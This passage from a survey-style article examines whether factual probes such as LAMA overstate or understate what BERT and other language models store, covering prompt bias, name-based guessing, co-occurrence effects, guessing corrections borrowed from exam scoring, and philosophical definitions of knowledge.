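Qin and Eisner addressed this concern more directly in an additional experiment, where they divided the data so that no answer in the tuning facts was also an answer in the test. Favouring the common answers from tuning could not help, because they were all wrong in the test. The trained prompts still improved the smaller BERT's score, but by 4.1 points instead of 14.7.

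In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with WIKI-UNI, a set of facts for the same 41 relations in which each relation's possible answers are equally frequent. They let the model choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace, so their scores are higher than those from the original LAMA procedure.

| Comparison, smaller BERT | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) | Gain (points) |
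|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Eisner, ordinary division | 34.1 | 48.8 | 14.7 |
| Qin and Eisner, no shared answers | 18.9 | 23.0 | 4.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, LAMA | 37.1 | 49.7 | 12.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, WIKI-UNI | 20.0 | 23.1 | 3.1 |

The starting prompts in the first two rows come from LPAQA's collection, and those in the last two are hand-written. In both comparisons, roughly three-quarters of the gain disappears when common answers no longer help. That share doesn't measure exactly how much the prompts teach the answers, because the facts tested also change. The remaining gain could even understate how much the prompts help draw out what the model knows, because prompts tuned on lopsided data are at a disadvantage when the common answers are wrong or rare.

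Xu and colleagues also measured the bias of each prompt by replacing the subject with a blank and seeing which answer the model ranked highest. Always giving that answer scores 16.5 percent on LAMA for OptiPrompt and 5.2 percent for the hand-written prompts. The first figure is almost the same as OptiPrompt's score on the network with random weights.

Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. For each question, they took the vector from which BERT predicts its answer and subtracted the corresponding vector for the prompt with no subject. OptiPrompt's score on LAMA fell from 49.7 to 34.1 percent, close to the 32.4 percent for hand-written prompts after the same correction. On WIKI-UNI, the correction raised both scores, and OptiPrompt still led by 1.5 points. They concluded that the scores of the supposedly better prompts come mainly from bias, though they treat OptiPrompt as a partial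 exception.

The corrected 34.1 percent is not an estimate of how many facts BERT stores. If BERT stores that someone speaks French and the prompt also favours French, subtracting the prompt's preference may remove an answer BERT would have got right without it. Xu and colleagues found that the prompt favoured up to about 90 percent of the answers lost through the correction. Guessing would produce this pattern, but BERT may also have stored some of those facts.

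### Reducing the bias during tuning

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, agree that optimized prompts are more biased than hand-written ones, but are less pessimistic about the scores. They used P-tuning, which trains a small network to produce the prompt vectors, and removed example facts until the two most common answers for each relation were no more frequent than the third. P-tuning's score on LAMA fell only from 49.4 to 48.8 percent. If its success depended mainly on the top one or two answers being overrepresented, the score should have fallen further.

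But three common answers remained, along with any patterns in the names. Another tuning method, which adds trained vectors to the hand-written sentence, scored 42.3 percent after the same treatment, down from 47.5. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to having fewer training examples.

They then kept all the examples and changed the loss. It now rewards prompts that make the candidate answers about equally likely when the subject is missing, and it pushes the model away from common wrong answers when the subject is present. P-tuning's score rose to 50.4 percent while its bias fell. A high score therefore doesn't require a strong preference for common answers, although the prompts could still learn from the example facts which names go with which answers.

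Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *SPE*, used the easy and hard split to argue that their gains were more than pattern matching. Their method trains a prompt to predict the answer from the subject and the subject from the answer. It takes the model's 15 most probable answers and ranks them again:

score of an answer = log (probability of the answer given the subject) + 0.8 × log (probability of the subject given the answer)

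When predicting the employer of the comedian Spike Milligan, P-tuning ranked Microsoft first and the BBC fourth, while the new method ranked the BBC first. Across LAMA, the new method beat P-tuning by 4.2 points on hard facts and 1.5 on easy ones, whereas optimized prompts usually bring larger gains on easy facts.

The second term reduces the advantage of answers that are common for every subject, which may explain why the hard facts gained more. But it also favors answers that fit the subject's name. The method correctly answers Brazil for the racing driver Rubens Barrichello, but that answer could come from stored information about him or from the sound of his name. Naive Bayes misses all the hard facts by definition, but a pretrained model was trained on many more names than a program fitted to 800 examples, so it might still guess some of those facts from names.

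## The case that even hand-written prompts overstate knowledge

Hand-written prompts are not fitted to example facts, so they cannot contain patterns learned from them. But a model also learns general patterns in pretraining, such as which first names are common in France and which cities often follow the words "was born in". A model that relies on these patterns can correctly guess facts it has not stored, without any prompt tuning, so even the original LAMA scores may be too high.

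### Names that give the answer away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that the smaller BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. That answer is less impressive because the model gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who were French-speaking actors too.

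LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") is a version of LAMA that measures how much names help, using two filters. The first deletes questions in which the subject's name contains the answer, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]", and removes 12 percent of the facts. The second applies to questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. It splits the person's name into words and tests BERT on each one with a prompt such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]". If the right answer is among BERT's top three for any part of the name, the filter deletes the question.

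The smaller BERT's average fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent, and the larger one's from 30.6 to 23.0 percent. (These averages include LAMA's additional questions about birthplaces, birth dates and places of death.) Some relations fell much further than others, as these results for the smaller BERT show:

| Relation | Questions removed (%) | Score on LAMA (%) | Score on LAMA-UHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
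| *Named after* | 75 | 61.6 | 5.0 |
| *Manufacturer* | 81 | 85.6 | 31.4 |
| *Native language* | 58 | 72.2 | 45.8 |
| *Place of birth* | 23 | 21.1 | 9.8 |
| *Capital of* | 7 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| *Member of* | 0 | 67.1 | 67.1 |

These figures imply that BERT correctly answered about 99 percent of the deleted manufacturer questions and about 92 percent of the deleted native-language questions. Those answers are weak evidence that BERT stores the facts, though it may well store many of them. Someone who had never heard of the Fiat Multipla could also tell from its name who makes it.

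The remaining questions might be harder for another reason, such as having more obscure subjects. One version of E-BERT, Poerner and colleagues' own method, replaces the subject's name with a vector for the Wikipedia article about that subject, so BERT never sees how the name is spelled. Its average score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent on the remaining questions. The vectors bring in information from outside BERT, so these scores don't measure what BERT stores, but they suggest that the remaining questions aren't much harder once names no longer matter.

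The nine-point fall does not measure how many answers BERT guessed, because the filters delete facts that BERT stores along with those it guesses, and they leave some helpful names in place. For example, they removed nothing from *member of*, although Naive Bayes predicts more than half of that relation's answers correctly from the names.

*BERT-kNN* (2020) draws a stronger conclusion, that BERT's knowledge is mainly guessing. Adding a search of Wikipedia to BERT raised its score on LAMA by about ten points, and by more on LAMA-UHN, even though BERT had already trained on Wikipedia. But the search added facts that BERT alone had got wrong. This is evidence that BERT fails to store or retrieve much of its training text, but it does not show how BERT arrived at its correct answers.

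### Different facts, similar answers

Besides guessing from names, a model can guess by favouring common answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested what happens when this strategy no longer helps.

WIKI-UNI, which Xu and colleagues later used, is a set of about 70,000 facts with equally frequent answers. For each relation, 50,000 facts with single-token answers were sampled from Wikidata. Facts whose answers were outside BERT's vocabulary were removed, and the rest were grouped by answer. Groups smaller than the median size were then deleted, and larger ones were cut down to the median.

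With LAMA's hand-written prompts, the larger BERT's precision was 30.36 percent on LAMA and 16.47 percent on WIKI-UNI. Its predictions changed far less than the facts did:

| Average over the relations | LAMA (%) | WIKI-UNI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with the most frequent answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Facts with one of the five most frequent answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Questions that got BERT's most frequent prediction | 31.1 | 27.1 |
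| Questions that got one of its five most frequent predictions | 57.9 | 52.2 |

Cao and colleagues also calculated the correlation between how often BERT predicted each answer on one set and how often it did on the other. The correlation was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. They found the same with mined prompts and with prompts generated by AutoPrompt. Results for the larger RoBERTa were similar, and its precision fell from 23.65 to 13.59 percent.

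The most damaging result is in the last row of the table. On WIKI-UNI, BERT gave one of its five favourite answers to a relation 52.2 percent of the time. No five answers are correct for more than 7.8 percent of the facts on average, so at least 44 of those 52 percentage points were wrong answers. BERT evidently falls back on favourite answers very often, and on LAMA, where five answers cover almost half of the facts, this must sometimes produce a correct answer by luck.

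### Prompts without a subject

Cao and colleagues traced these favoured answers to the prompts by replacing the subject with a blank, as Xu and colleagues later did. With "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", for example, the probabilities BERT gives to words for the final blank reflect only the wording of the prompt. This kind of preference is called *prompt bias*.

In more than half of the relations, these subject-free probabilities correlated with BERT's predictions on WIKI-UNI at above 0.6. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt supplies a set of likely answers and the subject only moderately influences the choice.

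The test does not fully support that description, because it compares overall frequencies, not individual answers. Suppose the prompt alone favours London 30 percent of the time, and BERT answers "London" for 30 percent of the people in the test. The frequencies match whether BERT gives that answer for people at random or mostly for people born in London. Those answers cannot all be right on WIKI-UNI, where London is no more common than any other answer, but BERT's precision there is still about ten times what one fixed answer per relation would achieve.

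Prompt bias alone also produces few correct answers with hand-written prompts. *UniArk* (2024) reports that LAMA's own prompts lead to the right answer in 5.23 percent of cases when the subject is missing, almost the same figure that Xu and colleagues found. The total effect of prompt bias could be larger. If BERT associates someone with Britain but with no particular city, a prompt that favours London may be enough to make it answer "London".

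Cao and colleagues then asked whether prompts score better when their bias happens to suit the benchmark. They measured the gap between the subject-free probabilities and the frequencies of LAMA's answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL divergence = sum over answers of P(answer) × log (P(answer) ÷ Q(answer))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Hand-written prompts had an average divergence of 12.27 and a precision of 30.36 percent, compared with 10.40 and 39.49 percent for mined prompts and 10.27 and 40.36 percent for AutoPrompt's. Cao and colleagues concluded that the better prompts fit the benchmark's answers more closely and do not retrieve more facts.

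By this measure, hand-written prompts suit LAMA worst, so prompt bias probably inflates their scores the least. The comparison casts more doubt on the claim that the 9 or 10 points gained by changing the wording represent stored facts than on the hand-written scores.

### A birthplace question about work

The three clearest examples from the larger BERT each compare a hand-written prompt with a mined one:

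| Relation | Prompt | Precision (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Work location* | X used to work in Y | 11.01 | 19.07 |
| *Work location* | X was born in Y | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| *Country of citizenship* | X is Y citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 |
| *Country of citizenship* | X returned to Y | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| *Instance of* | X is a Y | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| *Instance of* | X is a small Y | 52.60 | 13.98 |

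In a test of where people worked, the prompt "X was born in Y" scores almost four times as high as a prompt about where they worked. LAMA uses the same prompt to test birthplaces, where the larger BERT scores only 22.2 percent in Poerner and colleagues' results. The prompt therefore scores nearly twice as high on work locations as on birthplaces, although the two tests cover different people.

This could happen in at least two ways. The phrase may favour large cities that are also common workplaces, which would explain the very low divergence. BERT may also have stored some of these people's birthplaces, and many people work in the city where they were born. The second explanation involves real information about the person, but neither requires BERT to have stored anything about where that person worked. So a plain English sentence can score well on a relation without testing it. This sentence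 came from Jiang and colleagues' mined collection, but a person could have written it.

### Bad queries and rare answers

Defenders of the lower-bound view can reply that the hand-written prompts in these pairs are bad queries. "X used to work in Y" could just as well end in "advertising" or "films". When Cao and colleagues put example facts before this prompt, the share of answers that were cities rose by about 71 points, so at most about 29 percent had been cities before. The 11.01 percent figure probably leaves out many workplaces that BERT stores.

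The citizenship prompt is even worse. Poerner and colleagues tried it on both sizes of BERT and on several versions with added knowledge, and none scored above 0.1 percent on the full set of questions. Because the result hardly changes from model to model, it reflects the wording of the prompt rather than what the models store.

Bad queries also make the KL divergence harder to interpret. If the subject-free prompt favours adjectives such as "Norwegian", its divergence from a list of countries will be large. A prompt that makes BERT name countries will have a lower divergence and a higher score, even if it doesn't favour the most common countries. Some of the link between divergence and precision may therefore come from prompts that make clear what kind of answer is wanted, which is legitimate elicitation.

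Scores may also drop on WIKI-UNI because its facts are harder, not because other tests overstate knowledge. Giving every answer equal weight increases the share of facts about places, companies and professions that texts rarely mention, and models learn such facts less well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a language model with publicly available training data, through six stages of pretraining. The more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it, and this relationship grew stronger as pretraining continued.

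WIKI-UNI also comes straight from Wikidata, without LAMA's matching to Wikipedia passages, so some of its facts may be missing from BERT's pretraining text. Cao and colleagues did not match the two sets on how often that text states each fact. The 14-point difference therefore combines the effects of fewer lucky answers and fewer stored facts, and their experiment can't separate the two.

### A causal account of the score

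Much of the same team wrote a second paper on the problem, *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022). They diagrammed the influences on a probe score, identified three other than the model's ability, and tested them on 32 of LAMA's relations.

Hand-written prompts can overstate knowledge, first, because scores depend on how well a prompt's wording fits the model's pretraining text. When each relation was tested with several prompts of the same meaning, the larger BERT averaged 23.45 percent with the worst prompts and 46.73 percent with the best. On *languages spoken*, its score ranged from 3.90 to 65.44 percent depending on the prompt.

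The second is the name used for the subject. The larger BERT predicted "Washington" as the capital of "the U.S." but "Chicago" as the capital of "America". It predicted Berlin as the birthplace of "Einstein" and Vienna as the birthplace of "Albert Einstein", who was born in Ulm. Each of the four models tested kept the same prediction across a subject's different names in fewer than 40 percent of cases on average.

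The third is the overlap between the test and the pretraining text. GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, had scored much lower than BERT, but its training text did not include Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues further pretrained both models on 99,000 sentences from the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA. The medium-sized GPT-2 rose from 22.60 to 33.12 percent and the larger BERT from 39.08 to 42.51 percent, which reduced the gap from about 16 points to 9. The original comparison was therefore an unfair test of the two designs, but the overlap doesn't make either score too high, since a model trained on more of the facts may really store more of them.

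Their remedy is to average over many prompts and names:

adjusted score = sum over prompts and names of (probability of the combination × score with that combination)

Cao and colleagues assumed that all combinations were equally likely and estimated the sum from a sample. To test the method, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common overall ranking appeared in 25.5 percent of the selections with LAMA's original wording and in 68.5 percent after the adjustment. The adjustment makes comparisons between models more dependable, but every score in the average can still include lucky answers. Cao and colleagues say that biased probing can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

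### Words that occur together

Another possible shortcut is to choose a word that often appears near the subject, whatever the question. Testing this directly would require changing how often words occur together in the training text and pretraining the model again, which is very expensive. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) instead estimated the effect from existing models and their training text.

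For each subject, they found the candidate answer that most often appeared in the same sentence, and compared how often the model predicted that answer with how often it predicted the runner-up. They compared pairs that had occurred together a similar number of times. They also included prompts with a different relation but the same kind of answer, such as "X is not the capital of Y". A model that still answers "France" when X is Paris has probably ignored the rest of the sentence.

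The smaller BERT was 18.5 points more likely to predict an answer if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject, and the larger BERT was 19.8 points more likely. How often an answer appeared with the prompt had a smaller effect, of 12.4 and 9.3 points. The presence of the exact sentence in the training text added only 3.0 and 4.1 points. The effect of appearing with the subject was almost zero in models with random weights. It would have been 0.2 points for a program that always gave the correct answer, so it isn't just a by-product of correct answers.

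These figures don't show what share of the correct answers on LAMA are lucky, partly because many of the prompts were deliberately about the wrong relation. Elazar and colleagues also had to assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the training text and the predictions, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this.

The effect varied widely between relations. Across 25 retrained copies of the smaller BERT, it averaged 57.6 points for *capital of* and 1.9 for *place of birth*. The *capital of* result makes it hard to dismiss co-occurrence as mere guessing, because BERT's answers about capitals are among the best evidence that it stores facts at all. Paris and France occur together so often partly because Paris is the capital. The association is specific to the subject and comes from pretraining, but BERT may not have learned which relation connects the two names.

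In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) used fine-tuning to try to correct models' preference for words that often appear with a fact's subject. The models memorized the rare facts in the fine-tuning data but did not get much better at recalling other rare facts.

### Whether an educated guess is knowledge

Elazar and colleagues think that whether a model should guess from a person's name depends on its training text. If the text never mentioned where Enrico Fermi was born, a good model should infer from his name that he was probably Italian, and Rome is a sensible guess. But if the text did state his birthplace, a model that relies on his name has failed to learn the fact. They count such reliance against BERT because LAMA's facts come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data.

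A model that associates "Enrico" with Italy has learned something true about Italian names. That association is not knowledge about Fermi, and the model would make the same guess for an Enrico born in Buenos Aires. Someone can reasonably count the correct guess when estimating how often the model will be right on similar questions, but not when measuring what it has stored about Fermi.

Experiments on somewhat later models suggest that guessing and recall also differ inside the network. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2 about invented people, whose details the models could not have memorized. GPT-2 XL still gave thousands of answers that stayed stable when the wording changed and that matched a bias in the name or the prompt. A consistent answer therefore doesn't show that a model has stored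 a fact.

They then disrupted the subject's name inside GPT-2 XL and restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the original answer. For facts that the model seemed to have memorized, states in the middle layers at the end of the name mattered most. For answers that relied on names or prompt bias, no position mattered much more than the others. Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, likewise found that models represent co-occurrence and factual associations in different layers. Models could use factual associations in many kinds of reasoning, but co-occurrence helped little beyond simple questions.

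Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it answered them correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers, about 42 percent, probably relied on shortcuts such as names that hint at the answer. However, their filters detect only that a shortcut was available, so GPT-2 XL may have stored some of those facts anyway. The filters also missed some shortcuts, particularly hints in the names of things other than people.

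## When a score falls below or above the facts a model stores

Three quantities determine whether a probe's missed facts outnumber its correct guesses:

- K is the share of the tested facts that the model stores.
- r is the chance that the probe gets a stored fact right.
- g is the chance that it gets an unstored fact right.

The score S is then:

S = Kr + (1 − K)g

The first term covers stored facts that the probe gets right. The second covers correct guesses, whether they are blind or rely on clues such as the subject's name. (The equation also holds for LAMA's average over relations, as long as each fact counts as much towards K, r and g as it does towards the score.)

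The score is a lower bound on K only if correct guesses do not outnumber missed facts:

(1 − K)g ≤ K(1 − r)

Anyone who argues that every score is a lower bound is in effect setting g to zero. S then equals Kr, which can't be more than K.

### The same gain from elicitation or guessing

Suppose a model stores 30 percent of the facts. A probe gets 80 percent of those right and 10 percent of the others. Its score is 31 percent, which is slightly too high even though the probe misses a fifth of what the model stores. A new prompt then raises the score by 4.5 points. It could have done so by bringing out more stored facts or by guessing better:

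| | r | g | Stored facts answered correctly (points) | Unstored facts answered correctly (points) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.80 | 0.10 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 31.0 |
| Better elicitation | 0.95 | 0.10 | 28.5 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| Better guessing | 0.80 | 0.164 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 35.5 |

The two new prompts have the same score, so the score cannot show which change took place.

Better elicitation can also turn a lower bound into an overestimate, because it leaves fewer missed facts to offset the correct guesses. If g is 0.05 in this example, raising r from 0.80 to 0.95 takes the score from 27.5 to 32 percent. The first score is below the 30 percent of facts that the model stores and the second is above it, although the model stores the same facts in both cases.

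The direction of the error also depends on how many facts the model stores. With r at 0.80 and g at 0.10, the score is too high for a model that stores less than a third of the facts and too low for one that stores more. A model that stores 10 percent scores 17, and one that stores 60 percent scores 52. Their scores differ by 35 points, although the shares of facts they store differ by 50, because guessing raises the weaker model's score more and missed facts lower the stronger model's score more.

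The equation can be rewritten as S = g + K(r − g). If r and g are equal, K drops out and the score contains no information about it. This is roughly what happens with the AutoPrompt prompt that makes BERT answer "bishop" for everyone. As long as bishops are equally common among the people whose positions BERT stores and those whose positions it doesn't, the score is about 27 percent whether BERT stores all of these facts or none.

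### A bound that allows for guessing

A researcher who knew g could correct for the guesses. Since r is at most 1, S is at most g + K(1 − g). Rearranging this gives a corrected lower bound:

K ≥ (S − g) ÷ (1 − g)

The two prompts each score 35.5 percent, but the corrected bound is 28.3 percent for the one that elicits better and 22.8 percent for the one that guesses better. Both bounds are below the true 30 percent. The original prompt's bound is 23.3 percent, so the corrected bound rises with better elicitation but not with better guessing.

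The bound holds as long as the researcher's value for g is at least as high as the true guessing rate. A higher value only lowers the bound, but a value that is too low can make the bound exceed what the model stores. Suppose the same model gets every stored fact right on a probe and correctly guesses 20 percent of the rest, for a score of 44 percent. If the researcher assumes that g is only 0.10, the corrected bound is 37.8 percent, well above the true 30 percent.

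OptiPrompt's score of 48.6 percent on LAMA provides an illustration. With the 24.6 percent accuracy of Naive Bayes as g, the bound is:

(0.486 − 0.246) ÷ (1 − 0.246) ≈ 0.318

The same calculation lowers OptiPrompt's score on countries and capitals only from 59.6 to 59.5 percent. It lowers the score on *member of* from 64.0 to 10.9 percent, because Naive Bayes does almost as well as OptiPrompt on that relation.

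None of this establishes that BERT stores at least 31.8 percent of the facts. Naive Bayes's 24.6 percent is its accuracy on all the facts, but g applies only to the facts BERT doesn't store, and nobody knows which those are. Suppose BERT stores 40 percent of the facts. Naive Bayes would average 24.6 percent if it got 30 percent of the stored facts and 21 percent of the unstored ones right, but also if it got 15 percent of the stored facts and 31 percent of the unstored ones right.

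A pretrained model may also guess better than Naive Bayes, since it has learned far more about names. The bound depends heavily on the choice of guesser. Using the majority label's accuracy of 17.3 percent would put the bound at 37.8 percent. The three guessing programs that Zhong and colleagues used to define easy facts predicted about 31 percent of LAMA's facts between them, which would put the bound at roughly 26 percent.

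### Correcting for guesses in examinations

Examiners have dealt with a similar problem for about a century. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 258 sources and found 21 ways to score such questions. They trace the usual correction for guessing to 1924:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

A student who gets 60 of 100 five-option questions right and the other 40 wrong has a corrected score of 60 − 40 ÷ 4, or 50. Dividing this score by the number of questions gives the corrected bound with g equal to one divided by the number of options.

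Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, start from the same model. If k is a student's chance of getting the right answer from knowledge, the chance of a correct answer to a five-option question is k + (1 − k) ÷ 5. This is the score equation with r equal to 1 and g equal to one-fifth. In their simulations, three scoring rules, two of which penalized wrong answers, passed and failed exactly the same students once the pass mark was adjusted for each rule, because the rules only stretch or shift the same scale.

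For the same reason, subtracting one fixed guessing rate from every prompt's score cannot change which prompt scores higher. To compare a hand-written sentence with an optimized prompt, a researcher needs a separate guessing rate g for each, because the optimized prompt may well produce correct guesses more often.

Some tests of language models already use the examiners' formula, including *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of microeconomic reasoning whose questions have different numbers of options. But the formula assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer picks an option at random. Kanzow and colleagues expect most students to have partial knowledge and make informed guesses instead, and Pink and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves such guesses out. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) similarly notes that language models may exploit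 shortcuts in badly written questions. If a model beats random guessing when it sees only the options, it may be using such shortcuts.

Random guessing is an even worse assumption for LAMA. A random choice from its list of about 21,000 tokens would almost never be right, so the examiners' formula would leave the scores almost unchanged. But BERT's guesses are concentrated on a few likely answers, so g has to be measured.

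Examiners can also discourage guessing by letting students skip questions. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this on 31 language models, penalizing wrong answers so that random guessing scored zero on average. The models' ranking stayed close to their ranking by plain accuracy. The GPT models rarely skipped a question, while weaker models such as Command-R+ often did. A penalty can separate guesses from stored facts only if the model can tell when it is guessing and skips those questions.

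### Estimating r and g from repeated questions

Software that tracks students' progress uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a method closely related to the score equation. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) describes the method's "slip" and "guess" rates. The slip rate, which corresponds to 1 − r, is the chance that a student who has learned a skill answers incorrectly. The guess rate, which corresponds to g, is the chance that a student who hasn't learned it answers correctly. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) notes that the method treats all questions about a skill as equally hard and assumes the same rates for every student. But facts vary in how easy they are to guess. BERT, for example, can guess the maker of the Fiat Multipla far more easily than an obscure painter's birthplace.

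A single score gives one equation with three unknowns, but several questions about the same fact can provide more information. Three differently worded questions give eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The shares of the eight patterns add up to one, so seven of them can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns, K plus an r and a g for each question, so a researcher could in principle solve for all of them. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) proves when this is possible for a more complicated model, in which a question can require several skills.

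The calculation for three questions assumes that guesses on different questions are independent, both for facts the model stores and for facts it doesn't. Prompts often violate this assumption. If all three wordings bias the model toward London, it will answer all three correctly for people born there even if it doesn't store their birthplaces, and the calculation will count those birthplaces as stored facts.

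### Counting a fact if any prompt succeeds

Using many prompts can also make guessing a much bigger problem. Jiang and colleagues present their any-prompt figure of 52.6 percent for the smaller BERT as an upper bound on how well their prompts could perform. That figure can be treated as a lower bound on what BERT stores only if g is small for the whole set of prompts, not just for each one.

Suppose a model stores 30 percent of the facts, and each of 40 prompts gets 80 percent of the stored facts and 2 percent of the unstored ones right. Any single prompt scores 25.4 percent, safely below the true figure. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt gets an unstored fact right is:

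1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

The model will also give the correct answer for nearly every stored fact with at least one prompt. The combined score is about 69 percent, more than twice the share of facts the model stores.

Answers to prompts for the same relation are usually correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one is right by luck. If the 40 prompts fell into five groups and the prompts within each group always agreed, the 55 percent would fall to about 10. If all 40 prompts always agreed, it would fall to 2 percent. But prompts with different biases can do better than independent guesses. If each prompt always gave a different fixed answer, and each answer was right for 2 percent of the unstored facts, at least one prompt would be right for 80 percent of those facts without using the subject.

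Jiang and colleagues' results show that variety among prompts matters, but they don't explain why. Their mined prompts differed more from one another than their paraphrases did. On the smaller BERT, the best single mined prompts scored 31.4 percent, while the best from the hand-written prompts and their paraphrases scored 34.1. When a fact counted if any prompt produced the right answer, the mined prompts scored higher, at 50.7 percent compared with 47.9 for the others. More varied prompts may bring out facts that BERT learned in different wordings, or they may just produce more varied guesses.

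Correcting the 52.6 percent score would require knowing what share of the facts BERT does not store are still answered correctly by at least one prompt. If that share were 10 percent, BERT would store at least 47 percent of the facts. If it were 30 percent, the lower bound would be 32 percent, little more than the hand-written prompts' score.

The opposite rule is to count a fact only if the model succeeds every time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) gives the chance of randomly guessing the right answer among five options ten times out of ten as 0.0000001. But this rule also lowers r. A model that gives a stored answer 80 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, succeeds ten times in a row only about 11 percent of the time. Repetition also doesn't rule out biased guesses, because a prompt that always produces "bishop"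 will be right every time "bishop" is the correct answer.

### Which prompts should count

The any-prompt rule, under which a model knows a fact if some prompt elicits it, must also limit which prompts count. Otherwise, every model that can copy a word knows that Paris is the capital of France, because the prompt can be "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is [MASK]." The model can copy the answer from this prompt without using any stored facts, and it could copy "Lyon" just as easily if the first sentence named that city instead.

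Researchers can ban the answer from the prompt, but the prompt can still hint at it, for example by describing Paris as the city with the Eiffel Tower. They can also require the same prompt wording for every subject, as LAMA does. This prevents a separate hint for each fact, though the wording can still favour a common answer.

The any-prompt rule weakens even this protection, because it effectively chooses a prompt for each fact after seeing which one works. A choice among 40 prompts can then convey up to 5.3 bits for every fact, not just once for the whole relation. Jiang and colleagues report that LAMA's relations have about 151 distinct answers on average. Picking one of 151 equally likely answers takes about 7.2 bits, and the choice of prompt could in principle supply most of them.

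*Inside-Out* defines knowledge by how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones, and assumes that nobody has optimized the method on the fact being tested. This assumption rules out memorizing the test but allows the method to use patterns learned from similar facts.

Calderon and colleagues require only one success to count a fact as encoded, but they greatly restrict the prompts. Their two tests of encoding use only the Wikipedia text that comes before the answer. That text must not contain the answer, and the instructions for the automated process that builds the tests call for answers that are hard to guess. The model may not reason before answering, since it could then work the answer out from other facts. To count a model as knowing the fact, they require success on every ordinary question. They argue that one success in the original context is enough evidence of storage, while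 knowledge should survive a change of wording.

These restrictions should keep g low, but they can't guarantee that it is zero. The preceding text has a median length of 100 words, and a passage about a painter's schooling in Barcelona makes some birthplaces much more likely than others. A control that removes stored facts is more informative than a list of forbidden words because it can test whether a prompt would have succeeded equally well without the stored fact.

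### Stricter definitions of knowledge

Philosophers have long tried to say what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translated five philosophical accounts into conditions for language models. They also asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how far they agreed with each account:

| Account of knowledge | When a model knows a true statement | Responses |
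|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is confident in the statement and in everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% of philosophers disagreed; 52% of computer scientists agreed |
| Justified true belief | It is confident in the statement, and there is a justification for this | 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in its "knowledge bank" | 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreed |
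| Intellectual virtue | It believes the statement only because it aims at the truth | 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
| Useful prediction | It probably believes the statement and the relevant things that follow from it | 60% of philosophers disagreed; computer scientists were divided |

Fierro and colleagues say that most factual probes loosely follow the first or last account but don't test what else the model believes. They note that under LAMA's procedure, one successful wording is enough for a model to count as knowing a fact.

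They tried several of the definitions on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief test. It passes the justification test because it could produce a step-by-step explanation of why platypuses count as mammals, and it passes the prediction test because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right in most cases.

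A model can fail the true-belief test and still store the fact. Llama 3 very probably stores that platypuses are mammals, alongside an overgeneralization about eggs. On this account, knowledge depends on whether a model's beliefs fit together, whereas K measures only what the model stores, so a low score on a test of such knowledge is not evidence that K is low.

The stricter accounts also don't necessarily exclude the guesses that inflate probe scores. The philosophers behind the first two agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, one because a guess isn't a belief and the other because a guess has no justification. But Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief as high confidence in a statement relative to the alternatives. A model can be confident that a man called Jean speaks French without having stored anything about him. It may also give the consistent answer that he is from France,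 and offer his name as a justification.

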